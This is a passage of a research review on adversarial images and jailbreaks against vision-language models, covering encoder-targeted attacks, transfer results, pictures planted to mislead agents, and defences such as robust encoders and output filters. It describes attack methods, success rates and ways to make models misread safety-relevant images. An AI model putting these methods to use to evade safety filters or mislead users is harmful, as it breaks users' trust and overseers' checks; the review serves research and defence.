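Azulay's team also re-ran older attacks. One of them, FigStep, had worked on 90.4 per cent of requests against LLaVA-1.5 7B in 2024. In the new tests, it worked on 3.8 per cent against GPT-5.2 and about 10 per cent against each of the two Gemini models. Stricter grading explains part of the fall, because Zong's team had counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. But FigStep still worked on 49.1 per cent of requests against Qwen3-VL-235B and 45.9 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5, where it beat all four of the new picture attacks.

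## 2023 to 2026: attacks on deployed models and images planted by third parties

The optimised pictures of 2023 worked because the attacker had the model's weights and could compute gradients through the whole network. Companies keep the weights of their best models secret. An attacker can still look for a public part of the model, or optimise a picture on other models and hope it transfers, as adversarial images often do between classifiers.

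### An attack that needs only the vision encoder

Many open models, including LLaVA, use CLIP unchanged as their vision encoder. If CLIP produces nearly the same vectors for two pictures, the language model cannot distinguish them, even if they look very different to a person.

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, used this to split a harmful request in two. The text is a vague question about whatever the picture shows. The picture looks harmless, but they had adjusted its pixels to reduce the distance

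‖E(x) − E(t)‖,

where E is the encoder, x the altered picture and t a target picture of something forbidden. Nothing in this formula depends on the language model, so the attacker needs neither its weights nor its answers.

They tried four kinds of target on two open models, in eight categories of forbidden content. Three people judged the answers to 6,400 queries, and the table gives the share they judged harmful.

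| Target | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, encoded by CLIP's text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of written words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of the object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Text targets probably failed because of the modality gap, since an image optimised to match a text ends up unlike any real picture. Shayegani and colleagues warn that the lower rates for LLaMA-Adapter V2 do not mean it is safer. The model is worse at interpreting pictures, and it cannot answer a question about an object it fails to recognise.

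Both models use the same version of CLIP, so the attackers could use the same 64 pictures on both. An attacker can compute a picture once and try it on every product built on the same encoder, and keeping the language model secret protects a company little if its encoder is public. But the experiment tested only open models whose encoder the attackers knew. A company can train its own encoder or retrain a public one, and an outsider may not know which it has done. The attack then depends on whether a picture computed for one encoder also works on another.

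### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open VLMs. They built 18 of these, which let them vary the encoder and the language model separately. They optimised each image to make harmful answers to a set of requests more likely, then tested it with new requests. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers on whether they were both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim, and to what degree, so nonsense did not count as a success.

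The images always jailbroke the model they were optimised on. This took fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. But images optimised on a single model had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same encoder or language model.

Attacking several classifiers at once often produces images that transfer better to other classifiers, so Schaeffer's team optimised images against three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but failed on every model outside the group.

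They suggest that a picture gives the attacker too much freedom, since it can vary in many more ways than a short text. The search may therefore find a separate weakness in each of the eight models without needing one they share. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why eight models were as easy to jailbreak as one.

Attack images did transfer between nearly identical models. Schaeffer's team built several VLMs from the same encoder, language model and randomly initialised connecting layers, then trained them slightly differently. With the attack image, the attacked model scored about 87.5 per cent on the measure of harmful and useful answers. On models trained with additional data, the image raised the score from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60. The image also became less effective as the attacked model trained further. After three passes through the training data instead of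 one, that model scored about 40 per cent with the image and about 30 without it.

Transfer failed completely even when two models differed only in their number of training stages. Some developers train the connecting layers alone before training them together with the language model, as LLaVA's did, while others train both together from the start. An image optimised on a model trained in one stage had no effect on an otherwise matching model trained in two. Among the other near-copies, optimising an image on eight models at once brought its score on a ninth close to the maximum. An attacker might have such a collection if the target were a lightly retrained public model, but not if a company had trained the target in secret.

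Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they think a different way of optimising the images might have changed the result. They attacked no closed models, and most of their VLMs came from one family with similar designs. Earlier work on text attacks is another reason for caution, since Carlini and colleagues had failed to break Vicuna with text just weeks before GCG succeeded.

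An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues claimed that image jailbreaks transfer between open models. Schaeffer's team object that the paper counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success and did not report how often the models complied without an attack. When they gave LLaVA one of the paper's example requests without a picture, it wrote almost the same harmful answer, so the picture had not caused the jailbreak in that example.

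### Altered pictures that commercial models misread

Transfer works far better when the attacker only wants the model to misreport what a picture shows. The attacker usually chooses a source picture and a target picture, then alters the source within an ℓ∞ limit until several public encoders map it to vectors close to the target's. The attacker then asks a commercial model to describe the altered picture.

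In March 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* claimed success rates above 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In May, *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* showed eight commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describing the content the attacker had chosen.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested these methods and their own on newer models. They optimised their pictures on three public versions of CLIP without querying the commercial models. The table compares their attack with the one from May 2025.

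| Model | 2025 attack, 16/255 | 2026 attack, 16/255 | 2026 attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.2% | 52.0% |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.2% | 81.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 48.3% | 80.9% | 53.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50.1% | 85.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 41.4% | 83.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.2% | 79.7% | 25.0% |

Across ten commercial models, the new attack succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time at a perturbation limit of 16/255. The method from March 2025 averaged 36.2 per cent, far below the rate originally reported for it. The models were newer and the scoring may have differed, so the drop does not prove that developers had made their models more robust.

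The commercial model describes both the altered picture and the target, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as a success, which is fairly generous because a description that mixes the two pictures can qualify. The average similarity for the new attack was 0.65. In a second test that did not rely on this rating, Nie and colleagues asked six of the models specific questions about the original pictures, and the attack reduced their accuracy from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent.

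Longer reasoning did not help GPT-5.5, which misread 64 per cent of the altered pictures when it answered directly and 70 per cent when it reasoned at length. The increase may be due to chance, but a model that has already misidentified a picture is unlikely to correct the mistake as it reasons.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found that much simpler attacks are enough for many purposes. Its attack was plain PGD on public CLIP models, usually with a budget of 8/255. One experiment altered photographs of ten public figures so that models would mistake each person for each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. Four commercial models failed to name the real person in 84 to 96 per cent of these pictures, but they named the attacker's choice in only 22 to 54 per cent.

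Text in the image makes the attack harder, because these models read text well. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, and even then the models often mentioned the original text. In screenshots of news articles, altering only the photograph failed against every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked better, but the attack still failed when the user asked what the article said about the person.

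In October 2026, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* showed GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants. In another example, the attack only partly succeeded, shifting the descriptions of a bird towards metal and scissors. These are selected conversations from the companies' ordinary websites, so they show that the attack can work there but not how often it does.

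### Misreading a picture and breaking a rule

Unlike a jailbroken model, a model that misreads an image can mislead the user without breaking any of its rules, because it bases its answer on the misreading. More refusal training would not help, since the model detects nothing it should refuse.

This also limits the attacker, who can only get answers that would be honest if the picture really showed the target. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* gives the example of a false report that Elon Musk has died. No picture will make a model with access to current news say he has died when someone asks who died today. But an attacker who also writes the question can get around this. The researchers altered an image of a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire so that Grok would take it for a photograph of Musk, then asked who it was. Grok named Musk without mentioning a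 death, but people reading the exchange would see its answer beside the headline.

A rule that depends on what a picture contains can also fail if the model misreads the picture. Nie and colleagues asked two models to flag unsafe pictures in four categories, including violence and sexual content. The attack reduced GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent. Both models flagged most of the unaltered pictures, so the failure came from misreading the altered ones rather than from the models' rules.

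The two kinds of attack can overlap. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, the model processes an altered picture as if it showed a forbidden object, which people cannot see in it. The attack succeeds only if the model then answers a question about that object instead of refusing. If the model were better at refusing harmful pictures, the attack would fail even though the model still misread the picture.

### Why misreadings transfer better

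Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that an attack transfers between models if it changes something they have in common. Models trained for similar tasks tend to respond alike to the same input, but they can represent that input differently internally.

They illustrate this with two networks that compute exactly the same function, although the second network's internal vectors are a rotated copy of the first's. Any change to the input has the same effect on both. Now let an attacker change the internal vector directly. If the first network computes its output by multiplying this vector by weights w, the most effective change of a given length points along w. The same change in the second network has only cos θ times the effect, where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. For a random rotation in H dimensions, cos θ averages zero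 and has a typical size of

1/√H.

With H = 4,096, that is 1.6 per cent of the original effect, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction.

A picture affects the language model inside a VLM more like an internal change than an ordinary input, because it arrives through a projection that each VLM learned separately. Gupta's team compared the vectors of several VLMs just after this projection and found that no two models had similar vectors. They then optimised these vectors directly against the language model, bypassing the encoder and the projection, and the attack did transfer. An outsider could not do this, because users can send pictures but not vectors. But the result suggests that the projection is what stops image attacks from transferring, and so does the failure of attacks to transfer between Schaeffer's one-stage and two-stage twins.

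Text does not pass through the projection. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to optimise jailbreak text on pairs of VLMs and tested it on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. The experiments covered only designs that join a separate encoder to a language model, so the explanation may not hold for models that convert images into tokens. Rando and colleagues had also found no transfer between Chameleon models.

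Misreading attacks pass through the same projections and still transfer, probably because they target an ordinary meaning. If an encoder represents a picture as a dog, every VLM's projection has already been trained to pass "dog" on to its language model, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the projection does this. A jailbreak image may depend on vectors that no ordinary picture produces, and training doesn't push different projections to treat those vectors alike. No experiment has isolated this cause, but it would explain why sharing an encoder was enough for the attack by Shayegani's team and not for the one by Schaeffer's.

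The explanation applies to commercial models only if their encoders also resemble the public ones. Nie and colleagues could check this only for open models. They ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two versions of CLIP and the encoders of LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5, and measured how similarly the networks arranged the photographs relative to one another. The similarity was sometimes greater just before the last layer than in it. Their attack therefore targets several late layers at once, and it transferred much better than most earlier attacks, which used only the last layer.

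### Pictures planted for an honest user

A picture altered for a prompt injection can reach an honest user's model through a web page, a document, an e-mail attachment or a screenshot. White-box experiments by Bailey and colleagues showed that such a picture can closely control the model's answer. In practice, the attacker doesn't choose the user's question and may control only one picture among many.

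A planted picture must also look ordinary, unlike an image that a user makes for their own jailbreak. A seller's photograph has to attract customers, and a website may remove a picture that is obviously damaged. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* acknowledges that an attentive viewer may notice even changes of 4/255 or 8/255 at high resolution, because traces of the target can show through. But a dishonest seller has to fool only some viewers, and can test many versions on the commercial model before publishing one that works.

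Shayegani and colleagues ran a small test of this situation with three everyday requests: a cover letter, a message about groceries, and an e-mail asking for a day off. Each request came with a picture altered so that CLIP would represent it like one containing the attacker's content. They checked the replies by hand and found that content in 75 to 81 per cent of LLaVA's and 36 to 42 per cent of LLaMA-Adapter V2's, depending on the kind of target. They think LLaVA was more vulnerable partly because it was better at combining a picture with an instruction. Pictures that hid a direct command, such as one to reveal the model's earlier instructions, seldom worked.

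An attacker can also write the instruction in the picture. In 2023, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing both treated such text as an instruction, although Bing often ended the conversation when a user typed the same words into the chat. The attack needs no gradients or knowledge of the model, but the user may see the writing.

### When a model acts on screenshots

When a chatbot misreads a picture, the user can check its answer against the picture. An agent works in a loop in which it takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as clicking or typing, a program carries it out, and the agent takes another screenshot. A misreading can therefore lead to a purchase or a sent message before anyone has looked at the screenshot. The next screenshot shows the result, so later steps build on the mistake.

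*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* includes one test of a commercial agent, OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas. The team gave it a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch", with one product's picture replaced by a picture of a candy watch altered to resemble an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others. This was a single demonstration that ended with a recommendation, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds or whether Atlas would have completed a purchase.

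Letting an agent check pictures online may not protect it either. When the team altered a photograph of Donald Trump to match Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, Wu and colleagues (2024) altered one image on a simulated website, changing each pixel value by at most 16/256 of its range, and measured how often an agent built on GPT-4V carried out the attacker's goal instead of the user's. The success rate depended on how the agent processed images.

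| How the agent read pictures | What the attack was optimised on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| With captions from an open model | The captioning model itself | 75% |
| With captions written by GPT-4V | Public CLIP models | 43% |
| Without captions | Public CLIP models | 21% |

GPT-4V's weights were secret in all three cases. The agent was most vulnerable when its designers had added a public component to describe images to GPT-4V, because attackers could compute exact gradients for that component. As with a shared encoder, keeping the other weights secret did not protect the public component.

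Aichberger and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*, studied agents that operate a whole computer. They altered part of the screen, such as a section of the desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, so that an agent that captured it in a screenshot would carry out a harmful action. The patches also worked with user requests and screen layouts that the team had not optimised them for. But the attacker needed access to the weights of the models that controlled the agents.

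It is therefore uncertain whether such a patch would work on a closed commercial agent. Making an agent issue an exact command requires precise control, which has transferred badly between models. An attacker may need less control if the user has already asked the agent to buy something, because the agent then only has to mistake one product for another.

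## 2024 to 2026: defending models that read images

Most adversarial images optimised to attack these models work by changing the vectors that a vision encoder passes to the language model. A defender can train the encoder to keep those vectors stable, alter the image to disrupt the attack before it reaches the encoder, or train the language model to handle the changed vectors. Other defences leave the model as it is and check its answers or limit what it can do.

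### Keeping the encoder's vectors stable

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's image encoder so that small changes to a picture would barely move its vector. Their method, FARE, minimises the average over training pictures x of

max over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖²,

where E₀ is the original encoder, E is the copy in training, and δ runs over the changes within an ℓ∞ budget. As in adversarial training of a classifier, PGD looks for the worst δ before each update of the weights. If the loss fell to zero, the new encoder would also give every unaltered picture its old vector, so LLaVA could use it without any retraining. FARE needs no labels, and it took about 0.2 per cent of the computation that went into training CLIP.

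An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to match altered pictures with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This can distort the vectors for images outside those classes. TeCoA also compares only the directions of vectors, while LLaVA uses their lengths too.

Schlarmann's team put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 7B and attacked the whole model with full access to its weights, including the encoder's. The table gives the average score across two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. The captioning tests use CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100, so the averages are useful only for comparing encoders.

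| Encoder | Training budget | Unaltered pictures | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

Even the best encoder in the last column lost about 60 per cent of its score under attack. It also made LLaVA worse at ordinary tasks. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1 to 27.6 per cent, and the model's answers more often included objects that were not there.

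The defence did much better against attackers who wanted the model to produce an exact message. Schlarmann's team chose six messages, including a link to a website, and optimised 25 pictures for each with 10,000 steps of a PGD-like attack. LLaVA always produced the message with the original encoder, but with FARE trained at 4/255 it never did at attack budgets of 2/255 or 4/255. The team concluded that a third party could no longer carry out such attacks unnoticed. But when Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) raised the budget to 8/255 in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, most of the attacks on FARE succeeded. An attentive viewer may notice changes of that size, so the conclusion of Schlarmann's team may hold only for users who look carefully.

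Replacing the encoder also protected against pictures optimised on other models. Schlarmann and colleagues altered pictures to fool OpenFlamingo, another model built on CLIP, and then tested them on LLaVA. The pictures cut LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5 with the original encoder but did no measurable damage with FARE. An attacker who knows which robust encoder a product uses can optimise on that encoder instead, though this is harder.

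The team also ran the jailbreak attack of Qi and colleagues against each version of LLaVA. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests received a harmful answer.

| Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

Even at perturbations of up to 32/255, eight times the size used in training, the attack produced almost no additional harmful answers. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since they tried only one attack. The first row also shows that LLaVA answered about a third of the requests harmfully when given an ordinary picture. No encoder can prevent this, because the language model had never learned to refuse those requests.

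### Larger robust encoders

FARE must stay close to CLIP's original vectors. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust it can become, so they dropped it. They took encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on image-text pairs from the web, and trained LLaVA's projection and language model to work with them. Their strongest attack first optimises each picture against several correct answers, then attacks the pictures on which it failed again at higher numerical precision. The table gives results at 8/255.

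| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

A larger encoder of the same kind almost eliminated the loss of performance on ordinary pictures. On one captioning test it scored 122.7, compared with 121.3 for the original CLIP. Attacks could still cut its score by more than half, to 57.2.

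Adversarial training of the projection and the language model, with the encoder left unchanged, helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, it cut the captioning score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under attack at zero. This is probably because an attacker can move the original encoder's vectors so far that the later parts of the model have nothing reliable to learn from.

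Malik's team also tried an encoder trained only on ImageNet labels. Accuracy on questions about text in unaltered pictures was 9.8 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for CLIP. The team concludes that robust encoders for language models need adversarial training on pictures with text. But the ImageNet encoder was also a smaller network trained on far less data, so the comparison does not isolate the role of text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) applies a similar idea on a smaller scale, using captions instead of class names to guide CLIP's adversarial training.

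Delta2-LLaVA (2025) combines web-scale adversarial training of the encoder with adversarial training of the full model at 8/255. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025), McDonald, Lei and colleagues call it the most robust vision-language model they know of. On the four tests Schlarmann's team used, Delta2-LLaVA averaged 61.5 under attack at 4/255, while LLaVA with FARE trained at 2/255 averaged 20.1.

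None of these studies reports such results for a leading commercial model, and the expense is an obvious obstacle. Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University told Communications of the ACM, for *When Images Fool AI Models*, that adversarial training is harder for generative models because of their size and complexity, and often needs hardware that only certain companies have. A robust encoder also does not protect against a picture that openly shows a harmful request in writing, because the encoder is meant to represent the writing correctly.

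### Changing the picture before the model reads it

A developer can clean the input without retraining the model. The simplest method is to resize the picture, for example by averaging each block of four pixels to halve its width and height. If an attack raised two values in a block by 8/255 and lowered the other two by 8/255, the average is unchanged and that part of the attack disappears. But an attacker who expects the resizing can raise all four values, and the full 8/255 survives. Resizing is a weighted sum, so the gradient passes through it and PGD finds such patterns automatically. Choosing the size at random adds little protection, as Athalye and colleagues showed when they broke random resizing for classifiers.

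Malik and colleagues tested random noise as a defense for LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. They first assumed that the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know that the user adds noise. They then let the attacker use the standard countermeasure, which is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. In both cases, noise raised LLaVA's scores on attacked images from near zero to about the level of the robust models and hardly changed its scores on unaltered images.

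They attribute this to noise moving the encoder's vectors for an altered picture back towards those of the original. As they added more noise, the cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With a robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise had little to correct.

But the benefit did not hold against a fully adaptive white-box attacker. Malik's team therefore recommends noise only where the attacker does not know how the user processes pictures. An attacker who plants a picture on a website to target many different assistants may not know this, but a user who jailbreaks an open model at home does. Adding noise once also does not provide the guarantees of randomized smoothing, which depend on a vote over many noisy copies.

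Researchers have also tried purifying jailbreak images with a diffusion model, but DiffPure's record on classifiers is a reason to distrust early results. Purification may suit language models less well than classifiers, because redrawing small details could change a price or a name in a screenshot, and users often ask about such details.

A developer can instead use a filter that blocks dangerous pictures. The filter has to interpret the picture, so an attacker can attack it too. The attack by Nie and colleagues, for example, made GPT-5.5 miss most of the unsafe pictures it was meant to flag. Even a filter that interpreted every picture correctly would miss harm that arises only when the picture is combined with the question, as in VLSBench.

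Some researchers have tried to protect the model by adding a warning to the prompt that the image may have been altered. Earlier tests found that this helped against a weaker attack, but Malik's team used a stronger one and found only marginal gains for the ordinary model.

### Longer reasoning before the answer

A model that reasons before it answers might notice that an instruction is suspicious or that its first impression makes no sense. In 2025 Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by varying how long their models reasoned. According to McDonald and colleagues, more reasoning drove the success rate of many text attacks towards zero. But on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures altered in 2023 to fool Google's Bard, attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded 46 per cent of the time, and still 39 per cent with the most reasoning reported.

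McDonald's team proposes that reasoning helps only to the extent that the attacked input resembles the model's training data. If the encoder has already lost the content of the picture, further reasoning cannot help. Their example is an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Plain LLaVA described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Given only this description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the picture as "seashore", whether it reasoned briefly or at length. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and from that description Claude classified the picture correctly only with extended reasoning.

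The next experiment measured how many PGD steps an attacker needed to make a model misreport the shape, colour or texture of an object. The defender stated the truth in the prompt (for example, that a ball was round) and told the model to trust the text if the picture disagreed. Repeating the statement served as a crude substitute for longer reasoning. The table gives averages over twelve cases.

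| Model | 16/255, no statement | 16/255, repeated five times | 64/255, no statement | 64/255, repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE, 2/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | over 100 | over 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The lightly hardened model gained little at the large budget and more at the small one, as the hypothesis predicts, but standard errors of about seven steps make the second gain uncertain. Delta2-LLaVA gained most. At 16/255 no attack on it succeeded within the 100 steps that McDonald's team allowed, though this is far fewer than the 10,000 steps in Schlarmann's targeted attacks. At 64/255 the repeated statement slowed the attacks on average, but by the standard of Athalye and colleagues, slowing an attack does not count as stopping it. Users are also unlikely to supply such a statement, because someone who already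 knew that the ball was round would have no reason to ask.

Another of their experiments shows how much the results can depend on the set-up. An attacker tried to make the model repeat text in a picture, and the team added an instruction to ignore that text. The instruction made Delta2-LLaVA much more resistant, had almost no effect on the FARE model, and failed to protect plain LLaVA. However, the team had also written the beginning of the model's answer. Without that opening, the instruction made little difference.

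Their test on Attack-Bard used actual reasoning. The three smaller models chose among 30 labels and the two large ones among 1,000.

| Model | Unaltered, direct answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Altered, direct answer | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE, 2/255 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
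| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

On the altered pictures, only the two robust models' gains were statistically significant by the team's test. But plain LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points was only six pictures short of the FARE model's 9.5, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The large models are better evidence for the hypothesis, because their size did not make up for an ordinary encoder. The attack was also not adaptive, since all the models received the same pictures, which had been optimised on other networks.

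McDonald and colleagues also applied FARE to the encoder of InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved the model's accuracy on altered pictures only after this change. The exceptions were versions trained at 4/255, which were among the more accurate under attack to begin with but gained little from longer reasoning. The team suggests that training had already achieved most of the possible gain.

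Reasoning therefore supplements a robust encoder, but there is no good evidence that it can replace one. GPT-5.5 misread altered pictures about as often with long reasoning as without it. Wu and colleagues, cited by McDonald's team, found that longer reasoning can increase the risk when an attacker can see the reasoning or the model acts on its own.

### Training on internal vectors

A defender can skip the picture altogether and attack the vectors inside the language model during training. One way to write the objective is

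min over θ of the average of [ max over v of L(h + v, refusal) ],

where θ stands for the weights, h for the internal vectors that a harmful request produces, v for a change of limited length, and L for a loss that is small when the model refuses. The search for v is fast because vectors are continuous. In principle the training also covers text, pictures and sound at once, since all of them reach the model as vectors.

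The limit on v is hard to choose. Nobody knows in general how far an image can push the vectors in each layer, so a limit that looks large enough may exclude changes a real attacker would cause. If the limit is very large, the changed vectors of a harmful request overlap with those of harmless requests, and the model learns to refuse both.

Rando and colleagues group this method with training on known attacks, external detectors and random changes to the input. They object that none of these provides security that can be formally analysed or quantified, and report that the original tests of some of them overestimated their robustness. The same caution applies to the correction Liu's team used to undo the effect of adding a picture, because it was tested successfully on ordinary pictures. An attacker with the model's weights could include the correction in the gradient computation, because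 it only adds a fixed vector.

### Checking the answer

A vision-language model's harmful answers are text, even when the request arrives as an image. A filter that checks only the answer therefore has no image input for an attacker to manipulate. It works the same way whether the request was a coded picture, a riddle or plain words. Developers can build the filter from existing text classifiers, without changing the model.

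Azulay and colleagues ran a filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream, on the answers they had obtained with their coded pictures. The filter has only 0.6 billion weights, but it flagged most of the answers that fully complied with a harmful request and rarely flagged refusals. Some of the answers it missed may have been harmless answers that the judges had misgraded. They also cite Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, as evidence that larger filters can be accurate.

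The test covered only one of the four attacks, and nobody had designed that attack to evade a filter. The test also does not measure how often the filter would block ordinary answers, since a refusal is easy to recognise as harmless. That rate matters because harmful answers are rare. If 100 out of a million answers are harmful, a filter that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest would block 95 harmful answers and about 5,000 harmless ones.

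A filter that checks only a model's answer can miss some harms. If an altered picture makes a model recommend a candy watch as an Apple Watch, the recommendation contains nothing that a filter would flag. The book club's assistant poses a related problem. "She marries the doctor" gives away the ending of only one novel, and a filter that sees only this sentence cannot tell which novel the member asked about. Giving the filter the photograph of the cover would solve that problem, but an attacker could then alter the photograph to fool the filter.

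An attacker can also use the model's answer to attack the filter, for instance by having the model write in a form that the filter does not recognise. Rando and colleagues note that language models used as judges can themselves be attacked. The exact control over a model's output that Bailey and colleagues achieved makes this more worrying, because someone with the weights of both the model and the filter could search for text that passes the filter, then optimise an image that makes the model write it. Keeping the weights secret makes this much harder, since such exact control has rarely transferred to other models.

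### Limiting what an agent can do

When a model acts on a user's behalf, the harmful output may be a click or a payment. A developer can restrict such actions with ordinary software that doesn't depend on how the model interprets an image. For example, an e-mail assistant can leak private messages to a stranger only if it can both read them and write to new addresses. If a separate program lets it write only to the owner's existing contacts, a planted image cannot make it e-mail anyone else, even if the attacker controls every word the model writes.

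Such limits don't prevent mistakes within the permitted range. An agent with a spending limit of $300 can still buy the wrong watch for $200. Asking the user to confirm the purchase helps if the confirmation shows the seller's original picture, because a person will see a candy watch. If it shows only the agent's description, it repeats the misreading. Each confirmation also makes the agent less convenient, and a user who sees too many may stop reading them.

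Robots and self-driving cars leave less time for confirmation. Robey told Communications of the ACM that his group had studied language models that control such machines, and could easily make them act dangerously. He considers the finished system much more vulnerable than the model alone, particularly when it takes in both images and text. The companies that sell the models may never have tested them in such a system.

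### Why language models may be the harder case

Rando and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that the field has moved from a problem it could not solve to one that is worse in three ways.

Preventing jailbreaks is a harder problem to define than classifier robustness, because people disagree about which answers are harmful and an attacker can usually submit any input. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. Researchers would not have accepted that for a classifier, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can ruin it.

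The jailbreak problem is also harder to solve. Adversarial training needs a method that finds strong attacks automatically and with little computation. For text, people still find better attacks than programs do, for example by inventing a character for the model to play or leading it towards a harmful answer over several turns. Certified defences need a bounded set of changes, and jailbreaks have no such bound.

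This makes defences harder to evaluate. Suppose the judge used to score a defence misses 20 per cent of harmful answers. If the defence uses the same judge to block answers, it will let that 20 per cent through, and the judge will miss them again when scoring, so the defence will appear perfect. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

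*Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) tries to measure robustness without relying on attacks, and it shows how hard the third problem is. The method uses a diffusion model to generate variants of a picture, collects the model's answers to a set of prompts, and has a classifier estimate the probability that each answer is toxic. The score is about 1.25 times the average margin by which the probability of "not toxic" exceeds that of "toxic", counting negative margins as zero. Li, Chen and Ho present it as a certified ℓ2 radius that no future attack can refute. By this measure, most vision-language models were less robust than the language models they contain. Gemini's score changed considerably with Google's safety settings, and GPT-4V scored about the same as Gemini did on medium settings.

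However, an average is a poor guarantee for any single request. If the lead is 1 for nine requests and close to 0 for the tenth, the score is about 1.13, but a very small change might make the tenth answer toxic. Any error by the toxicity classifier also affects the score. The score may still be useful for ranking models, and Li and colleagues report that its rankings of three models agreed with those from actual attacks.

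### Replies to the pessimistic case

Jailbreaks are arguably simpler to prevent than adversarial attacks on classifiers, because a developer can make a chatbot safer by having it refuse more requests. A chatbot that refuses everything is perfectly safe from jailbreaks. A classifier that must name every object cannot refuse, and one that always gives the same label is right on only 10 per cent of CIFAR-10.

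How many harmless requests a model refuses depends on how well it separates them from harmful ones, which is again a classification problem. When Lee's team trained a model until it almost never gave harmful answers, the model also refused most of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Refusing harmful answers also does not stop a model from misreading pictures, because wrong descriptions do not form a class of answers that it could refuse.

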